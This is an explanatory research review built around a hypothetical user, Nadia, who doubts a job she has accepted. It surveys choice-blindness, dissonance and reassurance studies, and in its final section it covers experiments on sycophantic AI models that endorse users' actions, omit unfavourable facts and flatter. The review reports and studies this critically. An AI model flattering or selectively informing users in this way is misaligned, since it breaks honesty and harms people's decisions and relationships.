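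The first such experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Sometimes the experimenter had used a card trick to swap it for the rejected one. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), which describes a later repeat of the experiment, reports that the original 120 participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps immediately, or 26 percent counting suspicions reported later. In most other cases they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. These explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in certainty, detail or emotion.

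Researchers have found the same effect outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents, and asked them to explain their choice while tasting again. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people miss some false feedback even when told to look for it.

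Nadia would notice if someone swapped her job, but the experiments still matter to her case because they show that a person can sincerely give detailed reasons that had nothing to do with her choice. An assistant cannot tell from how fluently Nadia explains her decision whether she is describing what moved her at the time. But the results do not show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, since a choice between two faces takes seconds and may involve few reasons to remember. Philosophers also dispute what such research shows about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical reading of an older study by Nisbett and Wilson misidentifies what people can introspect about.

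### Whether giving reasons changes later preferences

Defending a choice can affect what a person prefers afterwards. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), by the Lund researchers who developed the method, reports that after a swap, people often came to prefer the face they had originally rejected. But the swap alone might have caused the change, so these results don't show what effect the explanation had.

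In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. The survey software then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. During a review of the answers, half the participants only read out the position shown on the screen, and the other half also explained it. People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people.

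In the two experiments combined, people who accepted an altered answer shifted their own view toward it. A few minutes later, the shift was about 20 points for those who had only read the answer out and about 30 for those who had also explained it. After a week, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points, respectively.

The difference may overstate the effect of explaining. About 55 percent of people who had to explain an altered answer corrected it, compared with 45 percent of the others, so those who still accepted it after explaining may have held weaker views from the start. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, which could be due to chance. Among accepted answers, longer explanations were not associated with larger shifts either. Having to give reasons seems to help some people catch a mistake and make others more committed to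 it.

Political opinions may also differ from other preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested preferences for faces and found that they changed, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the change had disappeared after a week.

In all these experiments, people came up with their own reasons, but an assistant might supply one, such as "You clearly wanted more room to grow." If Nadia doesn't remember exactly why she accepted, she could adopt this as her original reason, much as Henkel and Mather's students adopted choices they had never made. She might then repeat it in a later conversation, where it would look like independent support for her decision. None of these experiments tested this, and reading a reason may affect people less than producing one. Strandberg and colleagues cite an older study by Janis and King in which people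 who argued for a position aloud changed their views more than people who did not. Asking Nadia to list every reason she was right could therefore influence her more than giving her a list.

### Questions that recover the original reasons

An assistant can avoid suggesting reasons by asking about the decision as it happened. Petitmengin and colleagues tested one way of doing this when they repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After one of the swaps, each student had a long interview before seeing the photograph again. The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment when the pictures appeared, then asked questions such as "What do you look at first?" The interviewer never asked why, because the researchers believed that asking why leads people to justify a choice instead of describing it.

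Students detected 80 percent of the swaps after such an interview and 33 percent without one. The method is hard to use in a chat about a job, because trained interviewers spent 17 to 45 minutes on a choice made only seconds earlier and knew which photographs were false. The comparison group answered only a brief question, so the extra time thinking about the face may explain part of the improvement.

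An assistant could still borrow the idea by asking Nadia what she knew then: "Before you accepted, had you compared the new rent with the raise?" No experiment here tested that question. Lind and colleagues review an experiment that suggests asking about facts before feelings. After making several choices, some participants thought about how they had felt about the options, some reviewed the details, and the rest did neither. Among younger adults, thinking about feelings increased the bias.

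The assistant could also ask, "What was the best thing about the job you were leaving?" This may help because the bias tends to make people remember the rejected option as having fewer good points than it had. Mather and colleagues cite the closest test, in which people answered general-knowledge questions and then thought of arguments against their answers. This reduced their overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the same exercise would correct someone's memory of a choice.

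The third question is whether she has any message or note from the time. A list of pros and cons, or a text to a friend, stays the same while her memory changes. Henkel and Mather cite a study in which women remembered pregnancy and childbirth as more positive than they had recorded in their journals. Comparing memories with records can show that memory has changed, but the study did not test whether rereading a record corrects a person's account of a decision.

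Records can be biased too. In some experiments reviewed by Lind and colleagues, people distorted information in favour of the leading option before they had decided. A message Nadia wrote while she was still undecided would be better evidence than one announcing the move, which she may have written to persuade someone. If she discussed the offer with an assistant before accepting and can still open that conversation, it may show what she was weighing. She doesn't have to rely on memory for the salary and the rent, which she can check in the offer letter and the rental listing.

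## Does being told that one chose well reduce doubt or harden it?

Suppose an assistant tells Nadia, as she hopes, that she chose well. There are two rival predictions about how this will affect her view of the two jobs. Approval may leave her with less need to persuade herself, so she will distort the facts less. Or it may give her new material for justifying her choice, so she will distort them more. The studies in this section tested messages from shops, experimenters and other people, but none tested AI, so applying them to an assistant is an inference.

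### How approval could replace rationalization or feed it

Both predictions are compatible with dissonance theory. Festinger held that dissonance depends on the proportion of relevant considerations that count against a choice, with each one weighted by its importance. In its simplest form:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

Here D is the total weight of the considerations against the choice and C is the total weight of those in favour. Suppose both are 6 for Nadia, so her dissonance is 0.5. If approval adds 3 to C, her dissonance falls to 6/15, or 0.4. Without approval, she could reach 0.4 by playing down the drawbacks until D fell to 4. In this example, approval means she doesn't have to play them down to get the same relief.

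But an approving reply usually contains more than a yes. If the assistant adds that rent hardly matters for someone with her prospects, it lowers D directly by distorting how much the rent matters, so she doesn't have to do so herself.

The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Hunt, in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Post-Transaction Communications in Reducing Cognitive Dissonance*, considered measuring shoppers' dissonance this way but saw no ready way to identify all of a person's relevant thoughts and their weights. The example still shows that Nadia's doubt could decrease under either prediction. To distinguish the two predictions, a study has to measure not only how much doubt people feel but also what they think of the options or remember about them.

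Hunt describes two earlier experiments with different results. In one, by Jon Davidson, participants listened to a staged interview with a likable student called Bill. Some then rated Bill's personality, which made them think about him in detail, while others rated their own. Everyone was then made to read out negative statements about Bill that he could supposedly hear. Those who had thought about Bill in detail found it easier to resolve the conflict between liking him and criticizing him by lowering their opinion of him. Similarly, an assistant that goes over the merits of the new job may make it easier for Nadia to justify taking it. More information does not always have this effect. In Brehm's experiment, reading about both products did not increase the spread.

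In the other experiment, by Lance Canon, participants solved several problems. Canon told half of them that their answers were right and most other people's were wrong, and told the rest the reverse. Some then expected to defend their answers against probing questions, and others expected only to write a short essay supporting them. Participants who were told they were right and expected questions preferred to read articles that opposed their answers. Those who were told they were wrong and expected only to write an essay preferred supporting articles.

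Canon's result fits the finding by Hart and colleagues that people who have just received support are less drawn to information that agrees with them. But the two groups differed both in what they had heard and in how useful opposing articles would be to them, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of approval.

### Reassuring people who had just bought a refrigerator

Hunt tested reassurance on people who had made a real purchase. In the summer of 1968, the J. L. Hudson department store in Detroit gave him the names of customers who had recently bought refrigerators. He picked refrigerators because they were expensive and came in several brands with many different features. Staff also thought refrigerator buyers were more anxious afterwards than people who bought other things at a similar price. He randomly assigned buyers to get a letter, a phone call or no message.

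The letter was on the store's stationery and signed by the appliance department manager. It thanked the buyer, told her that other customers' experience with the brand had been "particularly favorable", and praised the refrigerator's performance and dependability. On the phone, Hunt introduced himself as a store employee, asked whether the buyer's old refrigerator was the same brand, and praised the new one in similar terms. Both messages gave her evidence in favour of the brand without saying outright that she had chosen well, so the experiment tested something close to endorsement.

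About a week after the purchase, interviewers visited the buyers, who answered six questions about doubt on a seven-point scale. The questions included whether they doubted their choice of brand, whether they had got a good deal, and whether they would recommend the store. They also rated the store and said how much of their shopping they planned to do there. Lower numbers in the table are always more favourable.

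| Average rating | Letter (43 buyers) | No message (66 buyers) | Phone call (43 buyers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the purchase | 1.90 | 2.11 | 2.31 |
| How unpleasant the store seemed | 1.85 | 1.95 | 2.40 |
| Expecting to shop there less | 2.70 | 2.92 | 3.30 |

Hunt had expected the call to reduce doubt the most, but buyers who got the call had the most doubt. The overall difference among the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The letter and call groups differed significantly from each other (p = 0.012), but neither differed reliably from the group that got no message.

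Even that difference is less certain than it looks. The reported probability counts only results in one direction, although Hunt had predicted the opposite. Counting both directions gives about 0.024, which is above the threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017, that a common correction for three comparisons would require.

The experiment also left little room to detect a benefit. Buyers who got no message averaged 2.11 on a scale where 1 was the lowest doubt, so most were already content. People who ask an assistant for approval may have more doubt, and reassurance might help them more.

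Interviewers reached only 152 of the 335 buyers in the original sample, or 45 percent. Among those interviewed, the group that got no message was about 50 percent larger than each of the others. If the groups started out the same size, the letter and the call may have discouraged some buyers from being interviewed, in which case the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Alternatively, Hunt may have assigned more buyers to the group without a message.

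### Why a reassuring call might raise doubt

Hunt suggested that buyers may have suspected an ulterior motive for the call, taken it for a sales pitch or resented the interruption. Buyers' ratings of the store support these explanations. Those who got the call rated the store as less pleasant than those who got no message did, and this was one of the clearest differences in the experiment.

Annoyance at the call could also have raised the doubt scores without making buyers less sure about their refrigerators. Two of the six questions were only about the choice of store, and two more could reflect feelings about either the store or the brand.

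The wording of the call may have contributed too. Asking whether the old refrigerator was the same brand could remind buyers who had switched of what they gave up. Unexpected praise for dependability might also make buyers wonder whether dependability was a problem. Hunt did not test either possibility.

Some of these problems would not arise with an assistant. Nadia asked for its opinion, so the reply does not interrupt her. But suspicion about motives could still matter. If she believes the assistant praises everyone's choices, its approval gives her little information about her own, and she may wonder why it didn't mention the rent.

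How outside influence affects doubt may depend on a person's self-confidence. Hunt describes Gerald Bell's interviews with 234 people who had recently bought a car. Among buyers with high self-confidence, those whom the salesman had easily persuaded had more doubt, but easily persuaded buyers with low self-confidence had little. Confident buyers may later wonder why they let someone influence them, while less confident buyers may find it comforting to have relied on someone else. Bell did not assign anyone to be persuaded, so other differences among the buyers could explain the pattern.

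### Reassurance can keep people from changing their minds

Hunt asked buyers how they felt, but reassurance could also affect what they do. Ivanov, Parker and Compton report in *The Potential of Inoculation in Reducing Post-Purchase Dissonance* that, in a 1970 study by James Donnelly and John Ivancevich, car buyers backed out of the purchase more often when they had not received reassuring information.

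This is the most relevant finding for Nadia before Friday, because these buyers, like her, could still back out. But its strength is hard to judge. Ivanov and colleagues describe it in one sentence and don't give the number of buyers or how often they backed out. El Sayed lists 15 studies of dissonance after purchases and records that Donnelly and Ivancevich used a chi-square test, which compares counts, but marks their sample size as not reported.

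Conflicting accounts of a 1963 study by James Engel are another reason for caution about a one-sentence summary. Ivanov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that new car owners look for information that supports their purchase. According to Hunt, however, Engel concluded that recent Chevrolet buyers had not favoured supportive advertisements, apart from one that listed prices.

If Donnelly and Ivancevich are right that reassurance kept some buyers from backing out, it would have helped those who were about to give up a good car over a passing worry and harmed those who had just realised they couldn't afford the payments. The seller benefits in both cases, but Nadia benefits only if she would have been wrong to withdraw.

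Lawmakers have given consumers time to cancel some purchases, such as most door-to-door sales in the United States, partly because they expect the effect of a sales pitch to wear off. Reassurance during that time could defeat the purpose. Nadia has a similar period that ends on Friday, and an assistant that tells her she chose well may make her less likely to use it.

At least one buyer in Hunt's experiment cancelled her order and bought a refrigerator from another store. Hunt left her out of the analysis because her answers were about the other store. That was reasonable for his purposes, but the average doubt scores therefore exclude a buyer who had reversed her choice.

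### Support from other people

People can find support for a choice by being told it was right or by seeing that others did the same thing. In a 2003 experiment, Blake McKimmie and colleagues made people feel hypocritical about not acting on their own attitudes and varied whether others appeared to have behaved the same way. Attitudes changed most among people who were thinking of themselves as members of a group and got no such support from the group.

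In the experiment, people with support had less need to change their attitudes, which favours the prediction that approval replaces self-justification. But the experiment concerned behaviour that clashed with an attitude, not a choice between two options. The support also came from a group that people belonged to, whereas an assistant cannot truthfully tell Nadia that it once moved for a job too. It could tell her that many people have second thoughts after accepting a job, which would normalise her doubt without approving her choice.

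Support of this kind can also mislead. Even if many people have accepted a raise that did not cover their new rent, Nadia would still lose 3,000 a year by joining them. Hearing about them might make her feel less foolish and so less inclined to defend the decision, but it could also make the loss seem acceptable. McKimmie and colleagues studied attitudes, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger for a practical decision.

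### Reassurance that includes the objections

Ivanov and colleagues argue that purely supportive messages protect a buyer's opinion poorly. Such messages give her reasons to be happy with her purchase but do not warn her that anything might challenge her opinion. When she later comes across an unfavourable fact, she has had no practice in dealing with it.

Ivanov and colleagues recommend a method based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. The theory compares resisting persuasion to resisting a disease. A message first warns a person that her view will probably be attacked, which should motivate her to defend it. It then presents some objections and refutes them, which shows her how to answer others. According to a 2010 analysis that Ivanov and colleagues cite, this protects people against objections the message did not mention as well as those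 it did.

Nadia's first rent payment could be such a challenge. If the assistant says only that she made a great choice, the payment may bring all her doubts back. If it tells her now that the move will leave her 3,000 a year worse off before tax, and that she might still want the job for the experience, the payment will not surprise her.

Ivanov and colleagues propose this use of inoculation but do not test it. Most of the experiments they rely on tested whether inoculation could protect opinions that people held before a purchase, or opinions that had nothing to do with one. In one, an inoculation message helped protect people's support for airbags in cars. It is therefore uncertain whether inoculation calms doubt about a completed choice. Warning a person that her view is vulnerable could even create doubt she did not have.

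Inoculation is also meant to make an opinion harder to change, whether or not the opinion is right. Advertisers use it so that customers keep favouring their brand when a competitor criticises it. An assistant that used it in the same way would mention the rent as an objection only to rebut it, and Nadia might end up more committed to a mistake than if the assistant had simply praised her.

An assistant can usefully raise the objection, provided that it answers honestly. Some objections have good answers. If Nadia worries that she will know nobody in the new city, but two close friends live there, the assistant can fairly reassure her by reminding her of them. The objection about rent has no good answer unless the job offers something worth 3,000 a year to her or she can reduce the cost. While the choice is still open, an objection without a good answer is a reason to reconsider.

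### Affirming the person instead of the choice

Approval may also relieve discomfort because it reflects well on the person. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that then-recent revisions of dissonance theory could be read as being about protecting self-esteem, whereas Festinger's original theory was about consistency between thoughts. They thought the theory had changed so much that it might count as a different one.

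Brown's *Purchase Related Regulatory Fit in Consumers* describes several of these revisions. Elliot Aronson argued that dissonance arises when people act against their positive view of themselves, for example by doing something incompetent or immoral. Claude Steele argued that the discomfort comes from a threat to a person's sense of being moral and capable. On Steele's account, Nadia could feel better without settling whether the job was right, if she were reminded of something else that makes her a good or capable person. She would then have less reason to defend the job.

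Steele and Thomas Liu tested this idea in experiments published in 1983. Students wrote essays against their own views, as in the classic test described earlier. Those who then filled in a questionnaire about a value important to them did not shift their views toward what they had written, even though the value was unrelated to the essay. Expressing the value seemed to remove their need to justify themselves.

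Praising people for a quality that their action puts in doubt can lead them to justify the action more. In a 1997 experiment by Hart Blanton and colleagues, students wrote an essay that conflicted with being compassionate. Those who were then told they were compassionate changed their attitudes more to fit the essay, while those told they were creative changed them less. Being called compassionate may have reminded students of the standard they had just failed to meet.

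Both experiments depend on essay writing, and the multi-laboratory replication mentioned earlier did not reproduce that method's basic effect, so it is less certain that either result would hold up today.

Niro Sivanathan and colleagues (2008) found similar evidence using a different method. They studied escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a course of action after learning that it is failing. Affirming an important value unrelated to the original decision made people less likely to put more money into a failing investment. Affirming a skill closely tied to the decision could make them more likely to.

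Together, these results suggest that "You're so good with money" would be a particularly bad thing to tell Nadia, because it would give her a reputation to protect just when she needs to compare the rent with the raise. Praise for something unrelated, such as her loyalty to her friends, should carry less risk, but it would be an odd reply to a question about a job, and she might see it as flattery or evasion. Participants in Steele and Liu's experiments expressed their own values instead of receiving compliments, so asking Nadia what matters most to her would be closer to what the experiments tested. If her answer is financial security, though, it would be related to the choice.

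Reassurance can also address how much a person is to blame. Brown cites Joel Cooper's example of someone who buys an interesting book and then learns that its author gives all his profits to the American Nazi Party. Cooper argues that the buyer would be upset but would feel no dissonance, because she could not have foreseen it. If Nadia's new employer unexpectedly cut her pay, an assistant could honestly tell her that she could not have foreseen it, but it could not say the same about the rent.

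Experiments on overconfidence suggest that an assistant might not need to praise Nadia. People who wanted to see themselves as good judges were more confident in their answers than their accuracy warranted. Boosting their feelings of self-worth reduced this overconfidence in one experiment, and making uncertainty less unpleasant reduced it in another. For Nadia, an assistant might say, "It's normal to feel unsure about a move like this, and you don't have to be certain today." This acknowledges her doubt and leaves her free to look at the figures before Friday. It might also make her more willing to look, but that is a guess, since the experiments measured confidence in judgments and not willingness to reopen a decision.

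## What does endorsement by an AI assistant do to people?

Hunt's refrigerator buyers may have suspected that the store praised their purchase to keep them as customers. An AI assistant isn't selling the thing people chose, so its approval might affect them differently. Researchers have been testing the effects of AI approval since 2025, and the results of the two most informative studies seem to conflict. In one, people who discussed a personal conflict with an approving AI model felt more in the right than people whose AI model disapproved. In the other, people who consulted an AI model that favoured the choice they were leaning toward ended up, on average, further from that choice than people who consulted nobody.

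Neither study quite fits Nadia's case. None of the experiments discussed here randomly assigned whether people would hear an assistant endorse a choice they had committed to but could still reverse, then recorded who backed out. Some findings are direct evidence about approval of past actions toward other people, and the rest concern opinions or choices not yet made.

### How often models approve of what people did

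*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. It measured the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm a user's action, out of those that clearly affirm it or decline to affirm it. Another language model classified the replies.

| Messages sent to the models | Number | Human rate | Average rate for models |
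|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | none given | 47% |

The study's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm someone's view. But the figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate in the second row is zero, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. For general advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39 percent, or more than twice as high.

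Two features of the measure make the models look more approving than they would to an ordinary user. The human rate for the forum posts is zero because the researchers picked posts where the verdict had gone against the poster. The rate also leaves out replies without a clear verdict. For a typical model, only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice counted, and explicit endorsements made up roughly a quarter of all its replies. However, a reply can approve without saying so, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the study that their conclusions held when they also counted implied approval.

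The human answers came from popular forum comments and professional advice columnists. In a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the study's experiments show a causal effect but questioned its methods. Meng objected that such answers may not reflect real social interactions, since "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with crowdworkers. Nobody has shown whether Nadia's friends would approve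 of her move more or less readily than strangers would.

### Three experiments about conflicts with other people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum. Other users had judged the person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the forum, and then wrote a message to the other party. Participants also rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

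In the third experiment, each of 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. The researchers steered people toward fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts, partly to avoid distress and partly because opinions about such conflicts have room to change.

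The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7. All the differences are statistically reliable.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed source also varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
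| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to consult it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgment were still substantial for real conflicts, but smaller, perhaps because people knew far more about their own quarrels than about a dispute they had just read. People who talked to the approving model scored about 25 percent higher on feeling they were in the right, which implies averages of roughly 5.2 and 4.2, and about 10 percent lower on willingness to repair.

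The messages to the other party showed the same pattern. Among people who had received disapproval, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval. This analysis was exploratory. It used messages written for the experiment, so it does not show how many people made amends.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, half the replies were warm and human-like and the others were neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, nor did it significantly change the effect of approval on either. This suggests that an assistant could speak warmly to Nadia without distorting her judgment, as long as it did not also tell her she was right. However, the experiment did not separately test acknowledgement, which is different from a warm style.

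In the other experiment with imagined disputes, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all the replies. Those who were told it came from a person trusted the source more, but approval influenced both groups about equally.

Cheng and colleagues also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If Nadia wants approval for leaving her mother, a reply that gives it may therefore not mention her mother or consider her point of view.

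### Approval compared with a neutral reply

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so their results do not show whether approval, disapproval or both changed people's minds. If people in the live chat would have rated themselves 4.2 without talking to anyone, approval caused the whole difference between 4.2 and 5.2. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, approval had no effect, and disapproval made them doubt themselves.

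The researchers explained that they had no neutral condition and that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval. That is a problem for any assistant that tries to acknowledge a feeling without judging the choice. Nadia might hear "It makes sense to feel unsettled" as approval, especially if the assistant does not mention the rent.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared approving and challenging models with a neutral one. To build the neutral model, they had a language model write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any approving language. Their main experiment had 1,364 participants. Over three weeks, some discussed personal matters with one of the three models, and the rest had no AI conversations. People who used the approving model felt more certain of their views than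 people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with the approving model in a single conversation did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who discussed one with the neutral model. Blame differs from feeling in the right or being unwilling to apologise, so this does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues. But together these results suggest that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from disapproval making people think again. If so, an assistant would also need to tell Nadia that her rent is rising by more than her pay, because withholding approval would not be enough.

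By contrast, when 391 people each rated a single conversation about a personal situation, those who had talked to the approving model reported gaining more confidence and clarity about what to do next than those who had talked to the neutral model (d = 0.39). Approval may therefore feel clarifying even when it does not make people more certain over several weeks.

### Thirty decisions with and without an AI conversation

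*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no advice. About 1,500 American adults each did ten of 30 decision tasks, such as choosing how much to invest, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and what to pay for two bags of coffee. Most choices affected participants' real earnings.

Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided alone. In others, they first spent about three minutes discussing the decision with an AI model, either a baseline version designed to resemble ChatGPT or a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

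On average, 62 percent of the points the baseline model raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more flattering version. The baseline model was also more likely to mention a given point when it suited the user.

If such advice entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between their average choices, in standard deviations. Without a conversation, the gap was 1.03. The baseline model lowered the choices of people who leaned toward a higher number by 0.113 and raised the choices of people who leaned toward a lower one by 0.103:

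change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The conversation closed about a fifth of the gap. Three of the tasks offered only two options, which can exaggerate this kind of effect. When the researchers used people's certainty about which option was best instead of their choices in those tasks, the reduction was 0.13, still reliably different from zero.

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the reduction was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10) in only 10. Only the coffee task showed an increase that met that threshold, and one such result among 30 could easily be chance. Of the 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields who predicted the effect before learning the results, 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

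On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline conversation reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. But there is no correct answer to how much of $3 a person should give away, so a smaller gap between generous and stingy participants is not necessarily an improvement.

With the more flattering model, the gap between people shrank by only 0.03, which could be chance. The extra flattery therefore removed most of the benefit of the conversation, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been with no AI.

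The researchers also sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some that powered leading consumer products in September 2026. On average, every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it. Most favoured the user somewhat less than the baseline model did, and there was no significant trend after 2024. The tendency that Cheng and colleagues found in older models had evidently not disappeared.

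### Whether people discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI models to favour them and correct for it. Suppose an assistant's information supports giving the stranger $1.50, but the assistant shifts its advice 50 cents toward the user's preference. A generous user is told $2.00 and subtracts 50 cents, a stingy user is told $1.00 and adds 50 cents, and both arrive at $1.50. If a more flattering model shifts its advice by 80 cents and users still correct for only 50, they arrive at $1.80 and $1.20, so the advice does less to bring their choices together.

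On this account, Nadia would learn more if the assistant mentioned the rent than if it approved of her choice, because an assistant that tends to take her side would be less likely to bring up the rent.

One piece of evidence for this explanation is that the baseline conversation brought regular AI users closer together than it did people who used AI less than weekly. Regular users may have learned what to expect. But the researchers did not assign people to use AI regularly, so regular users could differ in other ways.

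The conversations may also have worked simply by supplying information. The gap shrank more when the model stated more objective facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. It did not shrink more when conversations were longer or the model asked more questions, so extra time to think does not seem to explain the result. Points in favour of a person's leaning outnumbered points against it, and the points against did not appear to carry more weight. Something else must therefore have offset the slant. It could have been discounting, useful facts or both, but these comparisons are correlational and cannot show which.

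In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount an AI's flattery when warned to expect it. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict with an approving model. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw a stronger banner, which added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both banners reduced trust in the model and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

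This counts against a simple version of the discounting account, since people became more suspicious of the model but not significantly less convinced that they were right. But three of the four estimates for these banners were too imprecise to rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment also had no group with a neutral model, so it cannot show how much the approval influenced people to begin with.

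People may find it hard to discount an assistant's approval because they often don't notice its bias. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues described approving models as "objective" and "fair", and approval had more influence on those who thought the adviser was objective. Nadia could know that AI models flatter people in general and still believe that hers had judged her case on its merits.

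### How both results can be true

The studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann used two AI models that differed only in how far they favoured the user, and the more flattering one left people with opposite leanings 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the baseline model did. Cheng and colleagues also compared a more approving model with a less approving one, and found that more approval left people closer to their own side. The apparent conflict comes mainly from Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of AI with no AI, which Cheng and colleagues did not make.

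Timing could also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had clicked a button to show which way they were leaning and had lost nothing by it. The people in the live chat had already acted, and accepting criticism meant thinking worse of themselves. Jecker's experiment with records gives some reason to expect more resistance after a decision. But nobody has varied whether people consult an AI model before or after they commit, so this explanation is untested.

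The problems also differed in kind. A model can often help with an investment by supplying a fact or doing a calculation. In a quarrel, the most useful information may be how the other person sees it, and a model given only one side of the story lacks that information. Moral content alone does not seem to cause trouble, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with and without a moral side. But their moral tasks mostly involved small sums and strangers, and the researchers say that approval may have stronger effects where people's identity is at stake.

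Nadia has already accepted the job, as the people in the live chat had already acted, but she can still change her mind, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could. Comparing her rent with her raise is a calculation, so even a somewhat flattering assistant could help if it gave her the figures. Approval seems riskier when she asks whether she was wrong to leave her mother, because it may make her less willing to talk things over with her mother. This is an inference from experiments that each match only part of her situation.

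### What in an approving reply changes people's minds

An approving reply can contain praise, agreement and a favourable selection of facts. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tried to separate the effects of facts and validation in three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with AI models. Brief conversations with an approving model made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable model made them less so. One-sided facts accounted for the change in people's views, and validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

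After talking to the approving model, people were also more inclined to think themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the approving model as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, so the results may apply more to unusually agreeable or disagreeable models than to the assistants most people use.

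Conlon and Schwardmann's own results fit the finding about facts. The share of points that supported a person's leaning best predicted how far the gap shrank, followed by agreement and then flattery. So "Great choice!" may influence Nadia less than a paragraph about career growth that never mentions the rent, and that omission could mislead her even if the assistant never praised her choice.

Approval can also affect how people look for an answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover the hidden rule in a puzzle. Participants received feedback that tended to confirm their guess, feedback that tended to disconfirm it, or responses from an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to seek confirmation of what they already believe. Unlike many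 choices people have already made, though, the puzzle has a definite answer, and people's pride doesn't depend on a past guess.

### Whether people want more approval

People in all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated approving replies higher, and the researchers see this as an incentive for companies to keep models sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery. Their participants rated the more flattering model 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a marginally significant difference.

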